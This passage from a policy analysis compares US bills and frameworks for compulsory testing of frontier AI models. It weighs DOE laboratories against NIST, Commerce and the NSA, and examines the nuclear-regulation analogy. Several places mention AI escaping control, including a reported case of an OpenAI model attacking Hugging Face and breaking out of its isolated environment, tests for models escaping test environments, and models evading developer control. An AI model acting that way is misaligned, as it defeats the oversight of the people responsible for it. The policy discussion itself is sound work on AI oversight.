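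A separate team of federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to their models and facilities, and would review safeguards while models were still in development. The examiners would catch risks from models that a company uses internally but never releases. This arrangement would also separate the people who write the standards from those who enforce them, which Trump's June 2026 order does not do for hacking tests.

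The Federation of American Scientists proposes that defense FFRDCs check evaluations. It bases the proposal on FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and an agency authorizes it. The federation admits that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but thinks the centers' existing contracts and facilities make this manageable. DOE's laboratories also have secure facilities, but they are less independent of AI developers because several laboratories use the companies' models in their own research.

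### Commerce or the NSA instead

Most of the other bills put the Commerce Department or the NSA in charge. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organizations to assess developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senate negotiators from both parties have discussed letting the secretary send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

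H.R. 9363 (House Science Committee, 2026) would write evaluation duties into law, apparently for the NIST center. The duties include nuclear and radiological threats, which the center's current mandate leaves to DOE. Congress would need to say how the center and DOE should divide that work, or they could both test the same model or each assume that the other had done it.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. Reviews would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* lists chemical, biological and radiological weapons among the subjects of review, but not nuclear weapons, so DOE would presumably keep that subject.

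If the NSA missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This rule matters a great deal when there are few testers. Suppose the government has three teams and each needs 30 days per model, so they can test 36 models a year. If companies submit 50, Gottheimer's bill would be weak because they could release the other 14 untested. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, those 14 would probably have to wait, which would make the bill very unpopular with companies.

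| Proposal | Sponsor | Main mechanism | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Compulsory DOE program | Introduced, not law |
| ATOMIC Act | Maloy and Jacobs | Nuclear tests at the laboratories | Proposed, not law |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Unsigned | Joint hazard levels; federal examiners in companies | Policy outline |
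| FFRDCs as assessors | Federation of American Scientists | Defense research centers check evaluations | Policy proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Commerce licenses private assessors | Introduced; sponsors discussing changes |
| Legal basis for the NIST center | Obernolte | Permanent center with $20 million a year | Passed House committee |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer and Lawler | Compulsory NSA review | In two House committees |
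| Six-part framework | Senator Maria Cantwell | NIST standards, continuous testing, independent audits | Policy outline |

Several of these could work together. Under Cantwell's outline, NIST would write the standards (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*), but she also wants the laboratories to help lead the testing. She made this case at a hearing in July 2026 to Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, who agreed that the government should deploy its biologists and nuclear weapons experts, including those at the laboratories (Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October letter in which she and Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, pressed the administration for more rigorous tests, including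 tests of whether models can escape their test environments.

### What the laboratories would add

Staff with clearances are the laboratories' clearest advantage. Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations can help developers but lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. The argument is right about nuclear weapons and at least partly right about biology and chemistry, but it is much less persuasive for loss of control, where tests seldom require classified knowledge.

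The laboratories also have far more money than the NIST center. One-tenth of one percent of their federal research spending in 2024 was about $21 million, twice the center's annual budget. DOE cannot freely move that money, because Congress appropriates it for particular programs, but expanding the testing would cost little compared with what the laboratories already spend. The laboratories already have supercomputers, and Oak Ridge has used one for automated red-teaming.

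The laboratories' experience with dangerous materials could help with containing AI models. When OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, it broke out of an environment that was supposed to isolate it. Weapons laboratories have run isolated networks for decades, and they know that people make mistakes even with good procedures. Infrastructure is another strength. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, quotes the researcher Christopher Covino, who thinks the laboratories have the expertise, testbeds and relationships to lead the testing of AI systems that utilities might use. Livermore's Mjölnir testbed supports his view, though it is less than a year old.

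### What could go wrong

The laboratories' main advantage depends on secrecy. If Los Alamos reported that a model was safe, outsiders could not check the questions or the answers. The government has already made AI testing hard to follow. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes a letter from five Democratic senators about the government's unclear standards. A month later, CBS News found that the White House still had not published its testing framework. The laboratories could publish a model's overall hazard level and describe the test in general terms without revealing any weapons information, but a company would have to accept that the public might learn its model had done badly.

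Speed is a harder problem. Joe O'Brien, who co-wrote the IAPS piece, warns that hiring and clearances "operate at the speed of bureaucracy". DOE's quick approval route for research agreements also excludes classified work. A laboratory that began looking for staff and drafting a contract when a model arrived could easily use up a 30-day testing window before testing began. O'Brien proposes a reserve of experts who already have clearances, and DOE could sign contracts with developers in advance. Neither measure would help much if companies released more models than the government could test. O'Brien's colleague Theo Bearman therefore wants qualified outside evaluators to share the work.

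AI companies can pay far more than the laboratories can, but the laboratories' contractors are free of many federal pay limits, so the laboratories can probably compete for staff better than NIST can. This is a reason to use the laboratories if Congress wants more government testers quickly.

The most serious objection is that DOE promotes AI through the Genesis Mission, and Hawley and Blumenthal would have it also decide whether its partners' models could go on sale. Even honest testers might face managers who did not want a delay. Congress could reduce this conflict by having the laboratories report test results to an independent body that makes the decision.

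The laboratories have also published few experiments on loss of control, which Hawley and Blumenthal want DOE to evaluate. UK AISI and METR have much more public experience testing what models do on their own. The laboratories could learn to do this, but 90 days would not be enough for them to catch up.

### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

The unsigned framework proposes treating AI as the United States treats nuclear material, dangerous pathogens and weapons. Parts of this make sense. Nuclear safety rules require stronger protection for greater hazards, and a model that can help design a pathogen needs tighter security than one that summarizes email. Nuclear plant inspectors watch daily operations rather than waiting for an accident, and the framework's examiners would do much the same. AI companies could also report near misses, as nuclear plants do, since one company's report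 of an escaped agent may alert others to a flaw in their own systems.

DOE's hazard levels would be harder to copy for AI. They sort nuclear facilities by whether an accident could do serious harm only nearby, across the site or beyond it. Staff can start by measuring the radioactive material in the building, because physics limits how much damage a given quantity can do. AI has no equivalent quantity to measure. Training compute is easy to count but is a poor measure of danger, and a model's abilities can grow after testing if someone gives it better tools or finds a new jailbreak.

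A bigger problem with the comparison is that software is easy to copy. Suppose DOE divides 20 kilograms of plutonium equally among 10 vaults. A thief who robs one gets 2 kilograms, well short of the 8 that international inspectors treat as roughly enough for a bomb. But if a company keeps its model in 10 data centers, a thief can steal the whole model from any one of them. Guards can also notice missing plutonium by weighing what is left, whereas a thief who copies a model leaves the original on the company's server.

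A regulator can shut down a dangerous reactor, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so licensing has to work before release. It also does little about models from countries that do not take part. The chips that train large models are more like nuclear material than the models are, because they are scarce, expensive and physical. Governments can restrict chip exports and try to trace the chips, though smugglers can get around such controls.

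AI is easier to make safe than a nuclear reactor in one respect, as long as the model's weights are not public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every user at once, as OpenAI did when it fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a business day, while a reactor owner who discovers a design fault may need months to repair it.

The Atomic Energy Commission, from which DOE inherited its weapons laboratories, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress decided that these jobs conflicted and in 1974 created a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission to handle civilian regulation. Putting compulsory AI testing in DOE, which also runs Genesis, would recreate a version of the arrangement that Congress abandoned.

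Even a separate regulator can lose its independence. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* describes how executive orders in 2025 gave the White House budget office oversight of the commission's rules and shortened its licensing deadlines. The commission also had to consult DOE and the Defense Department on radiation limits. In work for the same institute, Guerra and Khlaaf criticize efforts to speed up plant construction by lowering established nuclear safety standards and using generative AI in licensing. AI Now is a strong critic of the industry, but its account suggests that an AI regulator would also come under pressure if its work slowed something the White House wanted.

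### The case for voluntary testing

Defenders of voluntary testing can argue that nobody yet knows what a compulsory test should measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a blueprint for federal rules and finds that the blueprint's main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet. A law requiring companies to pass a test would need a passing score. If lawmakers chose the wrong score, it could keep a useful model off the market or, worse, give a dangerous model official approval, and changing it might take another act of Congress.

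Voluntary standards are easier to correct. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* praises how NIST writes its guidance with industry and keeps revising it, and notes that companies are usually eager to adopt it. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI with the airplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and research. The column adds that the private sector knows more about AI safety than the government, so early access is useful mainly for giving officials a head start.

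Cooperation also gives testers access and information that a law might not. Developers have lent models with their safeguards removed to the NIST center, and have told British and American testers how their defenses work. A company facing a ban might provide only what the law required. This is the strongest argument for the present system, and companies do take part in it.

But they can stop, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped safety promises over the past two years. The group campaigns for regulation, but its claim is supported in at least Anthropic's case, since the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The comparison with early aviation is also uncomfortable because engineers learned from crashes. Semafor's columnist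 concedes that people who fear losing control of AI think it would be too dangerous for the world to learn that way.

Congress could require developers to provide their models for testing and answer questions, without setting a passing score, while NIST and the laboratories kept improving the tests. A court or a designated official could stop a release only on evidence of extreme danger. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with some of these features, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model that evades its developer's control. The draft does not include nuclear weapons, so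 a laboratory that found a model revealing bomb designs might have no legal way to stop its release.

### What could pass

None of these bills had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need the votes of four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster.

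A veto is a bigger obstacle. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, and he still resists anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Committees may also fight over who writes the law. Some incoming House committee leaders have already lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own authority.

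In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests using must-pass legislation to get around a veto. That route would suit the laboratories, because a spending bill could pay for more cleared testers and secure computers without imposing new rules on companies. The laboratories would still need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.
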